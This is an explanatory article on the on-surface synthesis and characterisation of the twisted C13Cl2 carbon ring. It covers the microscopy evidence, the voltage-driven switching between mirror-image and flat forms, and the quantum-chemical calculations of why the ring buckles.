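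The team evaporated the compound onto a gold surface colder than 10 kelvin and partly covered by islands of sodium chloride two atomic layers thick. They then worked at 5 kelvin, which keeps the molecules where they land, and in ultra-high vacuum, which leaves almost no gas for them to react with. To remove chlorine atoms, the researchers placed the tip over a single molecule, raised the tip 6 to 8 Å from its imaging height, and applied a pulse of 4.5 to 5 volts, typically for a few tenths of a second. The current during a pulse was only a few picoamperes. These pulses removed eight chlorine atoms and opened the carbon skeleton into a ring.

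The group had earlier made cyclo[13]carbon from the same compound in this way. Oxford Chemistry's *On-surface synthesis of an odd-number cyclo[13]carbon* describes the likely route. A six-membered ring that loses two chlorines becomes a benzyne, a reactive intermediate that can then split open in a retro-Bergman reaction. This turns the ring into a chain that contains triple bonds, converting sp² carbons into sp carbons. C13Cl2 presumably forms in the same way but keeps two chlorines.

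Ordinary synthesis in Oxford joined all thirteen carbons, and the microscope then removed chlorine atoms and rearranged the remaining bonds. Much of the publicity describes this process backwards. IBM Research writes that the team built the molecule "atom by atom", and IBM's press release uses a similar phrase, though it adds in the same sentence that the process removed atoms. Scientific American correctly describes researchers who "rip off certain atoms" from a larger molecule. IBM Research also mistakenly places the molecule on an insulating layer of gold, when the insulator is the salt on top of the gold.

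### The flat isomers

The pulses do not always leave the chlorines in the same places. Two chlorines on different atoms of a thirteen-membered ring can be from one to six bonds apart by the shorter route, so six isomers are possible, of which Rončević and colleagues report three. Only the isomer with the chlorines six bonds apart, the molecule claimed to be half-Möbius, was ever twisted. AFM images of the other two show flat rings, which the team takes as a sign that their ground states are triplets.

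A second piece of evidence suggests that one of the flat isomers is a triplet. The team imaged it while it lost an electron, at −1.8 volts, and while it gained one, at +1.4 volts, and the two images look alike. In a molecule whose electrons are all paired, the lost electron would leave a full orbital and the gained electron would enter a different, empty one. Similar images suggest that a single half-full orbital can both lose and gain an electron, as expected in a triplet.

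These isomers are a useful control, showing that neither the chlorines nor the surface makes every such ring buckle. They contain the same atoms as the twisted molecule, and the team imaged them on salt with the same kind of tip. The isomer imaged at both voltages is an especially close comparison because the team had earlier imaged the same individual molecule in both its twisted and flat forms, before voltage pulses moved its chlorines to other carbons. The conditions match less closely for the other isomer, which lay on one layer of salt instead of two.

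### Design or accident

Curioni and Rončević gave different accounts of how the molecule was discovered. In Curioni's, the design came first, which implies that the team knew what it was looking for. In Gizmodo's *Chemists Create Wacky ‘Half-Möbius’ Molecule, Quantum Computers Prove It’s the Real Deal*, Rončević said that the main challenge was "actually realizing what we have." The team was studying carbon rings and had also made one with two chlorines, but noticed that its orbitals were unusual only after coming back to it with the microscope. To understand the molecule, they then had to go back to theoretical work from as early as 1964, the year of Heilbronner's paper on Möbius rings.

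Most of this is Gizmodo's paraphrase, but it agrees with Rzepa's version. Curioni is not an author of the paper, though its acknowledgements thank him for discussions. Rončević's account of where the molecule came from is more convincing, but Curioni's description may fit the later experiments, in which the team deliberately looked for places on the salt where one form or another would stay put.

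### Evidence for a buckled ring

On defect-free salt, at voltages too low to disturb it, C13Cl2 always appeared in one of two twisted forms. Rončević and colleagues imaged one of them, the P form, by AFM at three heights. Atomic detail was barely visible at the greatest height, and the lowest was a few tenths of an ångström closer. The brightness varied strongly around the ring and differed between the two chlorines. From this, the team worked out which parts of the molecule point up and which point down.

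Brightness depends on height, but also on which atom lies under the tip and how far the CO molecule tilts. The team therefore started from a calculated shape and simulated the image it should give. The simulation treats the oxygen atom at the end of the tip as a ball on springs, adds up the forces on it from every atom in the molecule, lets it settle at each tip position, and converts the result into a frequency shift. The simulated images resemble the measured ones at all three heights, which supports the calculated shape because the team had not adjusted it to fit the images. The exact angles are less certain, because the comparison is by eye and a slightly more or less twisted ring might also match.

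Rzepa notes in *The first "half-Möbius" molecule* that this kind of microscopy cannot provide accurate geometries or bond lengths, so the team had to calculate them. The 24° twist between the two carbon–chlorine bonds is therefore a calculated figure, which the images support only approximately. Live Science's *A new twist on matter?* correctly describes one chlorine as pushed up and the other down, but it gives the twist of the ring itself as 90°, which is actually the twist of the orbital basis.

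#### Left- and right-handed forms

After switching, a molecule could show the mirror image of its earlier AFM pattern. The team assigns the two patterns to the M and P enantiomers. Both patterns came from one molecule, and low-voltage images before and after the switch were stable, so the patterns cannot come from separate molecules of different isomers.

Mirror-image patterns alone do not prove that a molecule is chiral. A flat molecule can lie on a salt crystal in two positions that are mirror images of each other, just as a flat letter R can lie face up or face down on a table. The team's calculations indicate that the flat triplet does this. Variation in brightness around the ring distinguishes the twisted forms. When the team imaged the triplet at sites where it was stable, the ring was almost uniformly bright. At some of those sites one chlorine was brighter than the other, but simulations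 of a flat molecule tilted slightly relative to the surface reproduce this difference.

The molecule's exact position on the salt provides another check on its shape. To find that position, the researchers used two tip heights in a single image. They brought the tip 2.6 Å closer over the bare salt at the top and bottom of the frame, to make the rows of ions visible, and raised it in the middle to avoid hitting the molecule. Extending the grid of ions across the frame then showed where the molecule sat and which way it pointed. For both enantiomers, the position and orientation agree with the calculated ones, as do the parts of the ring that stand highest above the salt. A wrong shape could have matched the AFM contrast by chance, but it would have been less likely to match the position and orientation too.

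The images are therefore strong evidence that the ring is buckled and has two mirror-image forms, which is the part of the claim that depends least on theory.

### The Dyson orbital

The team used STM images at the ion resonances to study how the electrons are arranged, because the positions of the atoms do not show this. Predicting such an image requires knowing which orbital the tunnelling electron enters or leaves. Electrons repel one another, so all of them readjust when another arrives. In the simplest picture, which leaves this out, each electron has its own orbital, and an extra one goes into the lowest unoccupied molecular orbital (LUMO) without affecting the others. In C13Cl2, there is also no single assignment of electrons to orbitals that describes even the neutral molecule well, so it is unclear what "the LUMO" is.

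The Dyson orbital avoids this problem by comparing the complete wave functions before and after the electron arrives. Neutral C13Cl2 has N = 112 electrons and its negative ion has 113. The Dyson orbital for the transition is

$$\psi_D(\mathbf r) = \sqrt{N+1}\int \Psi_N^*(1,\dots,N)\;\Psi_{N+1}(1,\dots,N,\mathbf r)\;d1\cdots dN$$

The integral runs over the coordinates of 112 electrons and leaves a function of one position, **r**, that of the electron added. For practical calculations, Rončević and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of ordinary molecular orbitals φ<sub>μ</sub>:

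$$\psi_D = \sum_\mu d_\mu \phi_\mu, \qquad d_\mu = \langle a_\mu^\dagger \Psi_{\text{neutral}} \,|\, \Psi_{\text{anion}} \rangle$$

Here a<sub>μ</sub><sup>†</sup> adds an electron to orbital μ of the neutral molecule, and d<sub>μ</sub> is the overlap between the resulting state and the actual negative ion. If the other electrons did not respond, d<sub>μ</sub> would be 1 for the LUMO and 0 for every other orbital, and the Dyson orbital would be the LUMO. When they do respond, several orbitals contribute to the Dyson orbital. An analogous formula covers the loss of an electron.

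The tunnelling current depends on this function because tunnelling moves one electron and turns one of these two states into the other. In a theory that the physicist John Bardeen proposed in 1961, the current is proportional to the square of an overlap between the wave function of the tip and that of the electron in the sample. If the tip's wave function is spherical and centred at **R**, this reduces to

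$$I(\mathbf R) \propto |\psi_D(\mathbf R)|^2$$

A constant-current image at an ion resonance is thus a contour map of the Dyson orbital's density, seen from above. Piccinelli and colleagues write that the orbital has "direct correspondence with STM imaging", which is true of its density. Because the density is the square of the orbital, the image does not show the orbital's sign.

The team took all its images with CO tips but simulated the STM images with a spherical tip. With a CO tip, some of the current passes through p orbitals on the CO molecule, and this part depends on how steeply the sample's orbital changes from side to side, not on its amplitude. The measured and simulated STM images should therefore differ slightly, even if the calculated orbital is exactly right.

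### The helical and flat orbitals

The orbital of the twisted form was hard to image because the molecule starts to switch at about 0.2 volts, below its negative ion resonance at about 1 volt. The team solved this by finding an M enantiomer next to three chlorine atoms on the salt. The electric field from charged atoms like these can hold the molecule in one form. This molecule stayed in place at +1.0 volt and 0.4 picoamperes long enough to record an image.

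Seen from above, an orbital that winds around the ring should look different from a flat one. Where its p orbitals stand upright, the density lies directly over the atoms. As they tilt, the density shifts towards the inside or outside of the ring, and where they lie flat there is little density for the tip to detect. Rončević and colleagues report that the measured image has a helical pattern and is an "excellent match" to the one simulated from the calculated Dyson orbital. They conclude that the in-plane and out-of-plane π systems have mixed.

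The flat triplet needed a different site, the edge of a salt island one layer higher than the surrounding film. The team imaged it there at −0.54 volts and 0.5 picoamperes, as it lost an electron. The image shows an untwisted orbital with density above and below the ring, and it also matches the simulation. When the team moved this molecule from the edge onto open salt, it took the twisted P form. The flat and twisted molecules therefore contain the same atoms.

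The two orbital images show different processes, since the singlet gains an electron and the triplet loses one. The team simulated the reverse process for each but did not measure it. The triplet's out-of-plane orbital is half full, so its image should look much the same whether the molecule gains or loses an electron, as it did for the flat isomer that the team measured at both voltages. A more serious limitation is that the triplet also has a half-full orbital in the plane of the ring, which the STM can barely detect from above. The image confirms that the out-of-plane orbital is untwisted, but the evidence for the in-plane orbital comes only from the calculation.

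The neighbouring charges also add some uncertainty to the singlet's image. The calculation represents the salt as two layers of point charges and appears to leave out the three chlorine atoms next to the molecule. Their field could distort the orbital slightly, but it is very unlikely to create a helical pattern that matches the one calculated without them.

### From an orbital to a topology

Scientific American reports that the microscope could resolve only "a hazy cloud", which the researchers had to interpret by comparing it with simulated images. The calculations behind those images use standard sets of functions fixed to each atom and include no assumption about a quarter-turn, so the comparison is not circular. A match is therefore good evidence that the calculated wave function is close to the real one, at least for the orbital that the electron enters.

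The match cannot show which topology to assign to that wave function. Descriptions that assign it different topologies still predict the same density everywhere, and so the same STM image. Rzepa's suggestion that the molecule might be an ordinary Möbius ring, and Wang and colleagues' objection to the whole half-Möbius description, both concern how to interpret the electronic structure. To infer a basis that turns by 90° from the image, one has to choose that basis first and then show that it describes the orbitals better than the alternatives.

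An ordinary orbital image can sometimes reveal relative signs, because a dark line between two bright lobes often marks a place where the wave function changes sign. But the half-Möbius sign change happens in the basis, not in the molecular orbital itself, so even a microscope that recorded signs would not show it. The image can show that the in-plane and out-of-plane orbitals mix, as the twisted basis requires.

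These results all come from individual molecules on a cold surface. Nobody has made enough C13Cl2 for X-ray crystallography, which revealed the shape of the 2003 Möbius hydrocarbon, or for nuclear magnetic resonance, the usual test of whether a ring is aromatic. Its bond lengths and its response to a magnetic field are known only from calculations. The surface also affects which form the molecule takes, and at some sites it holds the molecule flat. Gross told Scientific American that such molecules "would never be stable" in nature.

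## Switching the molecule between twisted and flat forms

The microscope images show C13Cl2 at rest. Rončević and colleagues also raised the voltage until a molecule began to jump from one form to another, and then timed the jumps. Unlike still images, these timings can be used to test what drives the change.

### The voltage threshold

On defect-free salt, the molecule keeps its handedness while the voltage between tip and surface stays below about 0.2 volts. It begins to jump at about 0.21 volts. The team recorded STM images at increasing voltages and a constant current of 0.4 picoamperes:

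| Voltage | Behaviour during an STM image |
|---|---|
| Below 0.20 V | No jumps |
| 0.21 V | About one jump every few minutes |
| 0.23 V | A few jumps per image |
| 0.26 to 0.31 V | Many jumps per image, which appear as noise |
| 0.40 V | Jumps faster than the 10 milliseconds spent on each pixel, so the image is a smooth average |

Even at the threshold, very few of the electrons that pass through the molecule cause a jump. At 0.21 volts, well over a hundred million pass through for each jump.

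Negative voltages of about the same size also make the molecule switch. This suggests that the electrons supply energy as they tunnel through, since an electron can lose energy to the molecule when travelling in either direction. Adding or removing an electron takes much larger voltages, and the two differ in size.

### Three levels of current

To track the jumps over time, the team fixed the tip over one spot on a molecule, set the voltage to 0.25 volts and recorded the current for 40 seconds. The current stepped between three levels. They matched the high level to the M form and the low level to the P form by comparing the levels with images and by imaging the molecule again after it had jumped. They assigned the middle level to the flat triplet.

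M and P lie on the salt in different orientations, so a fixed tip is above a different part of the molecule in each case. The team chose a spot where the three currents were easy to tell apart. The current levels therefore do not show that one form conducts better than another.

The current takes its middle value only while the molecule is switching. In one test, the team swept the voltage from +0.36 to −0.36 volts and back over a minute. Between −0.21 and +0.21 volts, the current never took the middle value. The molecule settled into one twisted form on the first sweep and the other on the return, and which form it takes is random.

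### How current affects the switching rate

If tunnelling electrons cause a jump, a larger current should make it happen sooner. Suppose a jump needs n electrons to deposit energy in quick succession. The chance of this happening in a given time grows as the nth power of the current, so the rate R at which the molecule leaves a form is

$$R = c\,I^{\,n}, \qquad \log R = n\log I + \log c$$

with c a constant. A plot of log R against log I is then a straight line with slope n. A process that needs one electron has a slope of 1, a process that needs two has a slope of 2, and one that happens without any help from the current has a slope of 0.

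Rončević and colleagues varied the current by moving the tip through 1.25 Å at a constant 0.25 volts. At each height, they measured the average time the molecule stayed in each form and took its inverse as the switching rate.

| Form the molecule leaves | Slope | Effect of ten times the current on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1.4 | About 25 times faster |
| P | 1.5 | About 32 times faster |
| Flat triplet | 0.2 | About 1.6 times faster |

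The researchers conclude that tunnelling electrons drive the molecule out of its twisted forms, through one-electron processes, two-electron processes or a mixture. Moving the tip also changes the electric field at the molecule, but much less than it changes the current, so the field is unlikely to explain such steep slopes. M and P are mirror images, so they should behave alike, and their slopes are nearly equal.

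The triplet decays mostly on its own. Its lifetime with the tip furthest away, where the current disturbs it least, suggests that it would last on the order of 0.1 seconds on clean salt with no current. The team attributes the current's small remaining effect to energy from tunnelling electrons, the electric field, or both. A lifetime of 0.1 seconds is long by molecular standards, but decay from a triplet to a singlet is usually slow because an electron must flip its spin.

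According to the team, the decay first produces a singlet that is still flat. This singlet is unstable and buckles almost at once into either M or P. A molecule that passes through the triplet can therefore change its handedness or return to the form it started from.

### Why the flat form dominates at higher voltages

The flat triplet is higher in energy than the twisted singlets, M and P, yet above about 0.28 volts, at currents of around a picoampere, the molecule spends most of its time flat. This is because raising the voltage sharply shortens the lifetimes of M and P but has little effect on that of the triplet.

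If every exit from a twisted form leads to the triplet, the molecule alternates between twisted and flat, and the fraction of time it spends flat is

$$f_{\text{flat}} = \frac{\tau_{\text{flat}}}{\tau_{\text{flat}} + \tau_{\text{twisted}}}$$

where τ is the average lifetime. Take 0.1 seconds for the flat form, as an illustration. If the twisted forms last 1 second, the molecule is flat 9% of the time. If a higher voltage cuts their lifetime to 0.01 seconds, it is flat 91% of the time. The current keeps lifting the molecule out of its lowest state faster than it can settle back.

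Above 0.32 volts, the jumps come too fast for the microscope to separate. The team extrapolated the current of the middle level from the range between 0.25 and 0.27 volts, where all three levels are visible, and the result agrees with the current measured above 0.32 volts. This supports the idea that the molecule still jumps at these voltages but spends most of its time in the middle state.

### Identifying the flat form

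Identifying the middle level as a flat triplet takes more inference than identifying M and P. The team can lower the voltage and take a clear image of either twisted form, but on clean salt the flat form decays long before an image is complete. An AFM image taken at 0.34 volts, where the molecule should be mostly flat, is blurred and shows several copies of the chlorine atoms. The researchers think the image combines two positions of the flat molecule with brief periods in the M and P forms, but they acknowledge that such images are hard to simulate and interpret.

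The two positions are mirror images of each other, and a fixed tip would normally draw a different current from each, as it does from M and P. However, the traces contain only one middle level. The team suggests that the tip may favour one position, or that the molecule may hop between them too quickly to follow. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

Better evidence comes from charged defects, whose electric fields can hold the molecule in one form. The team used voltages above 0.25 volts to move one molecule among several sites near chlorine atoms on the salt. It was flat at one site, M at another, P at a third and flat again at a fourth, and at each site it stayed unchanged long enough for a normal AFM image. The flat form is therefore a real state of the same molecule, not a blurred average of M and P.

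Defects can also hold a twisted form in place. The M molecule whose helical orbital the team imaged at 1.0 volts sat beside three chlorine atoms and withstood almost five times the voltage that makes a molecule on clean salt jump.

The triplet is the most plausible explanation of the middle level. The images show that the ring is flat, and the calculations indicate that a flat ring is stable only as a triplet. Separate calculations by Wang and colleagues also find that the flat singlet is unstable. It is the transition state between the two mirror-image forms, the highest point on the easiest path from one to the other, and a molecule cannot stay in that state for a tenth of a second. None of this evidence is a measurement of the molecule's spin, which would make the case much stronger.

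### A test for electric charge

Molecules on a salt film can gain or lose an electron and keep the new charge, because the film is insulating and slows the electron's escape or return. If C13Cl2 did this, the three current levels might come from different ions rather than from three forms of one neutral molecule.

Rončević and colleagues tested for this with Kelvin probe force spectroscopy, which measures how the force on the tip changes with voltage. The electrical attraction between tip and surface grows with the square of the voltage, measured from a balance point V*, so the frequency of the vibrating tip follows an upside-down parabola:

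$$\Delta f(V) = \Delta f_0 - a\,(V - V^{*})^2$$

An extra charge on the molecule would shift the parabola sideways, changing V*. A change in shape alone alters the other forces on the tip, which moves the parabola up or down.

The team swept the voltage between +0.5 and −0.5 volts while recording the current and the frequency. The parabolas for the three forms differed only in height, so all three forms carry the same charge. Each form covers only part of the sweep, with M and P near zero and the triplet mostly at the ends, but an extra electron should still be noticeable. The test only compares the forms with one another, so the conclusion that their common charge is zero also relies on the match between the orbital images and calculations for a neutral molecule.

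### The threshold and the calculated energy gap

The switching threshold agrees only loosely with the calculated energy difference between the forms. An electron at the 0.21-volt threshold can deliver at most 0.21 electronvolts (eV), less than half of the 0.44 eV that separates the twisted singlet from the higher-energy flat triplet in the team's calculations. Rončević and colleagues describe the agreement as reasonable and give the calculated difference only as a few tenths of an eV. The Quantum Insider's *(Half) Twisted Science* (2026) overstates the agreement by reporting that the threshold "matched" the predicted difference.

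Two electrons could together supply enough energy. At 0.21 volts they can provide 0.42 eV, which is close to 0.44 eV given the likely error in the calculation. The second electron would have to arrive before the molecule lost the energy from the first. At 0.4 picoamperes, electrons pass 0.4 microseconds apart on average, so this should seldom happen, but jumps near the threshold are also very rare.

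This explanation is hard to reconcile with the measured slopes for M and P, which are 1.4 and 1.5 but should be 2 if every jump needed two electrons. The team suggests that several electrons act together at low voltage and that single electrons cause more of the jumps as the voltage rises. But the team measured the slopes at 0.25 volts, where a single electron cannot supply 0.44 eV. Either the real gap on the salt is smaller than the calculated one, or some jumps do not go through the triplet.

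A molecule could avoid the triplet by passing directly from M to P over the flat singlet. Rončević and colleagues put the flat singlet 0.26 eV above the twisted form, while Wang and colleagues' most accurate method gives 20.1 kilojoules per mole, or about 0.21 eV. A single electron near the threshold could supply about that much energy. A mixture of these direct jumps and two-electron jumps to the triplet would produce slopes between 1 and 2, and the current traces would show some direct steps between the high and low levels. Counting those steps could test the idea. If the triplet lasts 0.1 seconds on average, only about 1% of visits to it would be shorter than a millisecond, so few steps through the triplet would look direct by accident.

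The threshold therefore supports only the approximate size of the calculated values. It also gives no evidence of whether the orbital basis turns by 90° or 180°, because any ring with two buckled forms and a flat triplet a few tenths of an eV higher could switch in much the same way.

### How much control the switching gives

Rončević and colleagues describe the switching as "on-demand" in the summary of their *Science* paper. The operator can choose when the molecule starts to jump and, by lowering the voltage, when it stops. On clean salt, it stops as M or P at random. To get a particular form, the operator has to check the result and try again if necessary, or move the molecule next to a defect that favours that form.

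STM at 0.15 volts can distinguish M from P without disturbing either, so the same tip can change the molecule's handedness and then read it. This is an unusual degree of control over one molecule. In IBM's announcement, Anderson calls it "amazing" that voltage pulses can interconvert the enantiomers. In 2010, Marcin Stępień and colleagues described a Möbius molecule that can switch between three topologies.

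### Possible uses

Rončević compares the result to the beginnings of spintronics, which uses electron spin as well as charge in electronic devices. In IBM's announcement, he says "topology can also serve as a switchable degree of freedom" for controlling materials. He gave Gizmodo the example of disk drives. He also suggested that molecules with unusual topologies might support quantum sensors, but prefaced the idea of quantum applications with "If we are being very optimistic". According to Gizmodo, the team does not yet know where the molecule could be useful.

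Spin became useful in disk drives because the electrical resistance of certain layered metals depends strongly on whether their magnetic layers point the same way. Resistance is easy to measure, so a small sensor can read a magnetic bit. Nobody has yet measured a comparable effect of half-Möbius topology. The differences in current between M, P and the triplet come mainly from how the molecule lies under the tip.

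One candidate is spin–orbit coupling, the interaction between an electron's spin and its motion around the nuclei. Rončević and colleagues calculate a coupling of 2.3 cm⁻¹ between the singlet and the triplet, which they consider relatively large and attribute to the difference between helical and flat orbitals. They suggest that it could lead to spin-momentum locking, in which the direction of an electron's spin depends on its direction of motion. The coupling is equivalent to about 0.0003 eV, less than a thousandth of the calculated gap between the two states. Chlorine may also contribute to the coupling, since heavier atoms have stronger spin–orbit coupling. Repeating the calculation for C13H2, which has no chlorine, would help separate the two causes.

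The other candidate is magnetism. The team expects the molecule to respond strongly to an external magnetic field, and suggests that a current through such a molecule might also produce a large field. Nobody has measured either effect. Wang and colleagues calculated that the twisted form is only weakly antiaromatic, while the flat singlet carries a strong ring current, which gives some reason for caution about the expected response to an external field. However, the experiment produces a different flat state, so their comparison does not show how the magnetic response would change when the molecule switches.

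In the longer term, Rončević and colleagues imagine networks of molecules with switchable or braided topologies. Gross told Live Science that the team could explore rings with several half-Möbius twists.

### Practical limits

The team makes each molecule with its own series of voltage pulses and has switched molecules only one at a time, at 5 kelvin in ultra-high vacuum. The tip must be within about a nanometre of the molecule to switch or read it. The triplet lasts no more than a fraction of a second without a continuous current or a suitable defect.

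Temperature would be a problem even for a version of the molecule that could survive in air. The small energy barrier that lets 0.2 volts switch the molecule also lets heat do so. A standard estimate of how often a molecule crosses a barrier of height E is

$$R \approx \frac{k_{\mathrm B}T}{h}\,e^{-E/k_{\mathrm B}T}$$

where T is the temperature, k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and h is Planck's constant. With the calculated barriers of 0.21 to 0.26 eV, the rate at 5 kelvin is effectively zero. At around 100 kelvin the molecule would change hands about once a second, and at room temperature hundreds of millions of times a second or more. A device that stored information in the direction of the twist would need either constant cooling or a related molecule with a much higher barrier, which would also be harder to switch.

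## Conventional calculations of why the ring twists

Rončević and colleagues attribute the buckling of C13Cl2 to a helical pseudo-Jahn-Teller effect, in which the flat singlet lowers its energy by taking a left- or right-handed shape. The evidence for this comes from calculations, most of them on ordinary computers. These calculations are difficult because the simplest methods of quantum chemistry describe the flat singlet badly.

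### Determinants and active spaces

A Slater determinant is the wave function for one definite assignment of electrons to orbitals. Each orbital has two places, one for each direction of spin, so a determinant amounts to a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every occupied place. For two electrons in places f and g, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big[f(1)\,g(2)-g(1)\,f(2)\big]$$

The function changes sign when the two electrons swap, as it must for electrons, and it is zero if f and g are the same place.

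The Hartree–Fock method uses a single determinant and looks for the orbitals that give it the lowest energy. Each electron then responds only to the average field of the others. A more accurate wave function is a weighted sum of determinants σ<sub>i</sub>:

$$\Psi = \sum_i c_i\,|\sigma_i\rangle$$

If the sum includes every possible determinant, the result is exact for the chosen set of orbitals. C13Cl2 has far too many determinants for this. The basis set that the team used to find the molecule's shape provides 218 orbitals for 112 electrons, which allows roughly 10<sup>105</sup> determinants. Piccinelli and colleagues put the limit for exact solutions on classical computers at about 10<sup>11</sup>.

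Chemists therefore pick an active space, a small set of electrons and orbitals that they treat exactly. The team's active space is (12,12), meaning 12 electrons in 12 orbitals. The 50 orbitals below it stay full and those above it stay empty. Six of the 12 electrons have each direction of spin, and each group of six can occupy the 12 orbitals in 924 ways, so the number of determinants is

$$\binom{12}{6}^2 = 924^2 = 853{,}776$$

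This space holds only half of the molecule's 24 π electrons. A space with all 24, in 24 orbitals, would have about 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> determinants. According to Piccinelli's paper, (12,12) is already close to the largest space that chemists can handle routinely.

The complete active space self-consistent field method (CASSCF) finds the weights of these determinants, adjusts the shapes of the orbitals to lower the energy, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It works well when a few determinants have large weights. It misses most of dynamic correlation, the many small adjustments by which electrons keep out of each other's way, because these involve huge numbers of determinants outside the active space. CASPT2 adds an estimate of their effect from second-order perturbation theory:

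$$E^{(2)} = -\sum_k \frac{|\langle k|H|0\rangle|^2}{E_k-E_0}$$

Here H is the energy operator, 0 is the CASSCF state, and k runs over the states outside the active space that interact with the CASSCF state. A state k lowers the energy more if it interacts strongly with the CASSCF state or is close to it in energy.

Rončević and colleagues used CASPT2 to optimize the shapes of the singlet and triplet, for an isolated molecule and for one on salt. They applied a standard empirical shift to CASPT2's energy denominators because the method otherwise tends to place states with unpaired electrons too low in energy. The calculated gap between the singlet and the triplet therefore depends somewhat on the size of this shift.

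### Why the flat singlet needs several determinants

The average number of electrons in each orbital shows how far a state is from a single determinant. If one determinant with all its electrons paired fully described the state, every orbital would hold two electrons or none. In the team's calculation, two orbitals of the flat singlet hold 0.97 and 1.02 electrons. After the ring buckles, they hold 1.5 and 0.5.

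If these two orbitals shared just two electrons, always as a pair, the numbers would directly give the weights of two determinants. The weights would be almost equal in the flat singlet and about 75% and 25% in the twisted singlet.

Wang and colleagues also find that one determinant dominates the twisted singlet. Its weight is 86% in their CASPT2 calculation, which uses a smaller (8,8) active space, and about 61% in a CASSCF calculation with the (12,12) space. They conclude that methods built on one determinant can describe this form accurately. The flat form is harder to describe, which matters because the energy gained by twisting is the difference between the energies of the two forms.

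### Counting electrons in the flat ring

The flat triplet has about 13 π electrons out of the plane and 11 in it, with one unpaired electron in each system. The carbons bonded to chlorine split the in-plane system into a five-atom chain along the six-bond stretch of the ring and a six-atom chain along the seven-bond stretch.

In Hückel's simple theory, a chain of N atoms has the levels

$$E_k = \alpha + 2\beta\cos\frac{k\pi}{N+1}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,N$$

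Six electrons fill the three lowest levels of the six-atom chain. In the five-atom chain, four electrons fill two levels and the fifth occupies a level at α alone, where it neither strengthens nor weakens the bonding. The unpaired in-plane electron should therefore be mainly on the six-bond stretch, where the frontier orbitals of the twisted singlet also wind most strongly. The second unpaired electron is in the out-of-plane ring.

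Buckling lets the two systems mix into one with 24 electrons, which can fill 12 orbitals completely.

Electron counting alone does not show that the ring must twist, however. The unpaired in-plane electron could instead join the out-of-plane system, leaving 14 electrons out of plane and 10 in plane. Both numbers fit the 4n + 2 rule, so this flat ring would have closed shells and should be aromatic. Comparing its energy with those of the other possibilities requires the full calculation. An early calculation by the team, which forced the two systems to stay separate, gave this flat arrangement and put its energy about 0.8 electronvolts (eV) above that of the twisted form.

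### The helical pseudo-Jahn-Teller effect

In the ordinary Jahn–Teller effect, a molecule has two electronic states of equal energy at a symmetrical shape, and it distorts in a way that separates their energies. In the pseudo-Jahn–Teller effect, the two states differ in energy, and the molecule distorts only if the distortion mixes them strongly enough. Square cyclobutadiene is the standard example, and the team describes C13Cl2 as highly analogous to it.

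A model with two electrons and two orbitals shows how the effect works. Let a be the half-filled out-of-plane orbital of the flat ring and b the half-filled in-plane one. A singlet with one electron in each has the spatial wave function

$$\psi = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big[a(1)b(2)+b(1)a(2)\big]$$

Now combine the orbitals into two new ones:

$$h_+ = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_- = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

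The proportions of a and b vary along the six-bond stretch, so the lobes of h<sub>+</sub> turn one way and those of h<sub>−</sub> turn the other. Reflection in the plane of the ring exchanges the two. Written in terms of these helical orbitals, the same wave function is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big[h_+(1)h_+(2)-h_-(1)h_-(2)\big]$$

The flat singlet is thus an equal mixture of two configurations, one with both electrons in a left-handed orbital and one with both in a right-handed orbital. The description with two unpaired electrons refers to the same state, but uses a different set of orbitals.

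Cyclobutadiene works the same way. In the square molecule, one half-filled orbital lies on atoms 1 and 3 and the other on atoms 2 and 4. Their sum is bonding between atoms 1 and 2 and between atoms 3 and 4, while their difference is bonding along the other two sides.

| | Cyclobutadiene | C13Cl2 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical shape | Square | Flat ring |
| Half-filled orbitals | One on each pair of opposite atoms | One in the plane, one out of it |
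| Their combinations | Bonding along one pair of sides or the other | Left- or right-handed helix |
| Distorted shapes | Two rectangles | The P and M enantiomers |
| Symmetry lost | Quarter-turn rotation | Reflection in the plane |

There is a second singlet, ψ′, with a plus sign between the two configurations. Suppose it lies higher than ψ by an energy Δ. In the flat ring the two states cannot mix, since reflection reverses the sign of ψ but not that of ψ′. Once the ring buckles by an amount Q, they can. If the coupling between them is FQ and the stiffness of the carbon skeleton is K, the energy of the lower state is

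$$E(Q) = \tfrac12KQ^2 + \frac{\Delta}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{\Delta^2}{4}+F^2Q^2}$$

For small distortions, this is approximately

$$E(Q) \approx \tfrac12\left(K-\frac{2F^2}{\Delta}\right)Q^2$$

If 2F²/Δ is greater than K, any small distortion lowers the energy, and the ring distorts until the stiffness of the skeleton stops it. The flat ring is then at the top of a barrier between two equally deep minima, with the left-handed configuration dominant at one and the right-handed at the other. If Δ were zero, the ring would always distort, which is the ordinary Jahn–Teller effect.

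The model also explains why the triplet stays flat. Buckling lowers the energy of one helical orbital and raises that of the other by a similar amount. In the singlet, both electrons can occupy the lower orbital. Two electrons with parallel spins cannot share an orbital, so the triplet has one in each, and the two energy changes roughly cancel.

In the team's calculations, twisting lowers the singlet's energy by 0.26 eV. On salt, the relaxed singlet has one carbon–chlorine bond tilted 15.2° from the average plane and the other tilted 9.5°, for a total twist of about 24.7°. The triplet's total twist is 2.0°, and its energy is 0.44 eV higher than the twisted singlet's.

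The 0.26 eV may include more than the effect of twisting. The team calculated the energy of the flat singlet at the triplet's lowest-energy geometry, instead of optimizing a flat geometry for the singlet itself. Some of the energy released could therefore come from changes in bond length within the plane.

### Chlorine, salt and the lengths of the two stretches

The salt has little effect on the twist. The calculated angle is 24.3° for an isolated molecule, almost the same as on the surface. The chlorines are not essential either. Replacing them with hydrogen in the calculations increased the singlet's twist to 40.2°. The chlorines matter mostly because they turn two of the thirteen carbons into sp² atoms and divide the ring, as any other single atoms in their place would.

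The ring's two unequal stretches favour different geometries. In allene, a chain of three carbons joined by double bonds, the groups at the two ends are perpendicular. In a chain of four such carbons they lie in the same plane, and the two arrangements alternate with each added carbon. The six-bond stretch of C13Cl2 has seven carbons, counting the two at its ends, so it favours perpendicular ends. The seven-bond stretch has eight and favours ends in the same plane. Because the stretches share the same two end atoms, the ring cannot adopt both arrangements and twists modestly as a compromise.

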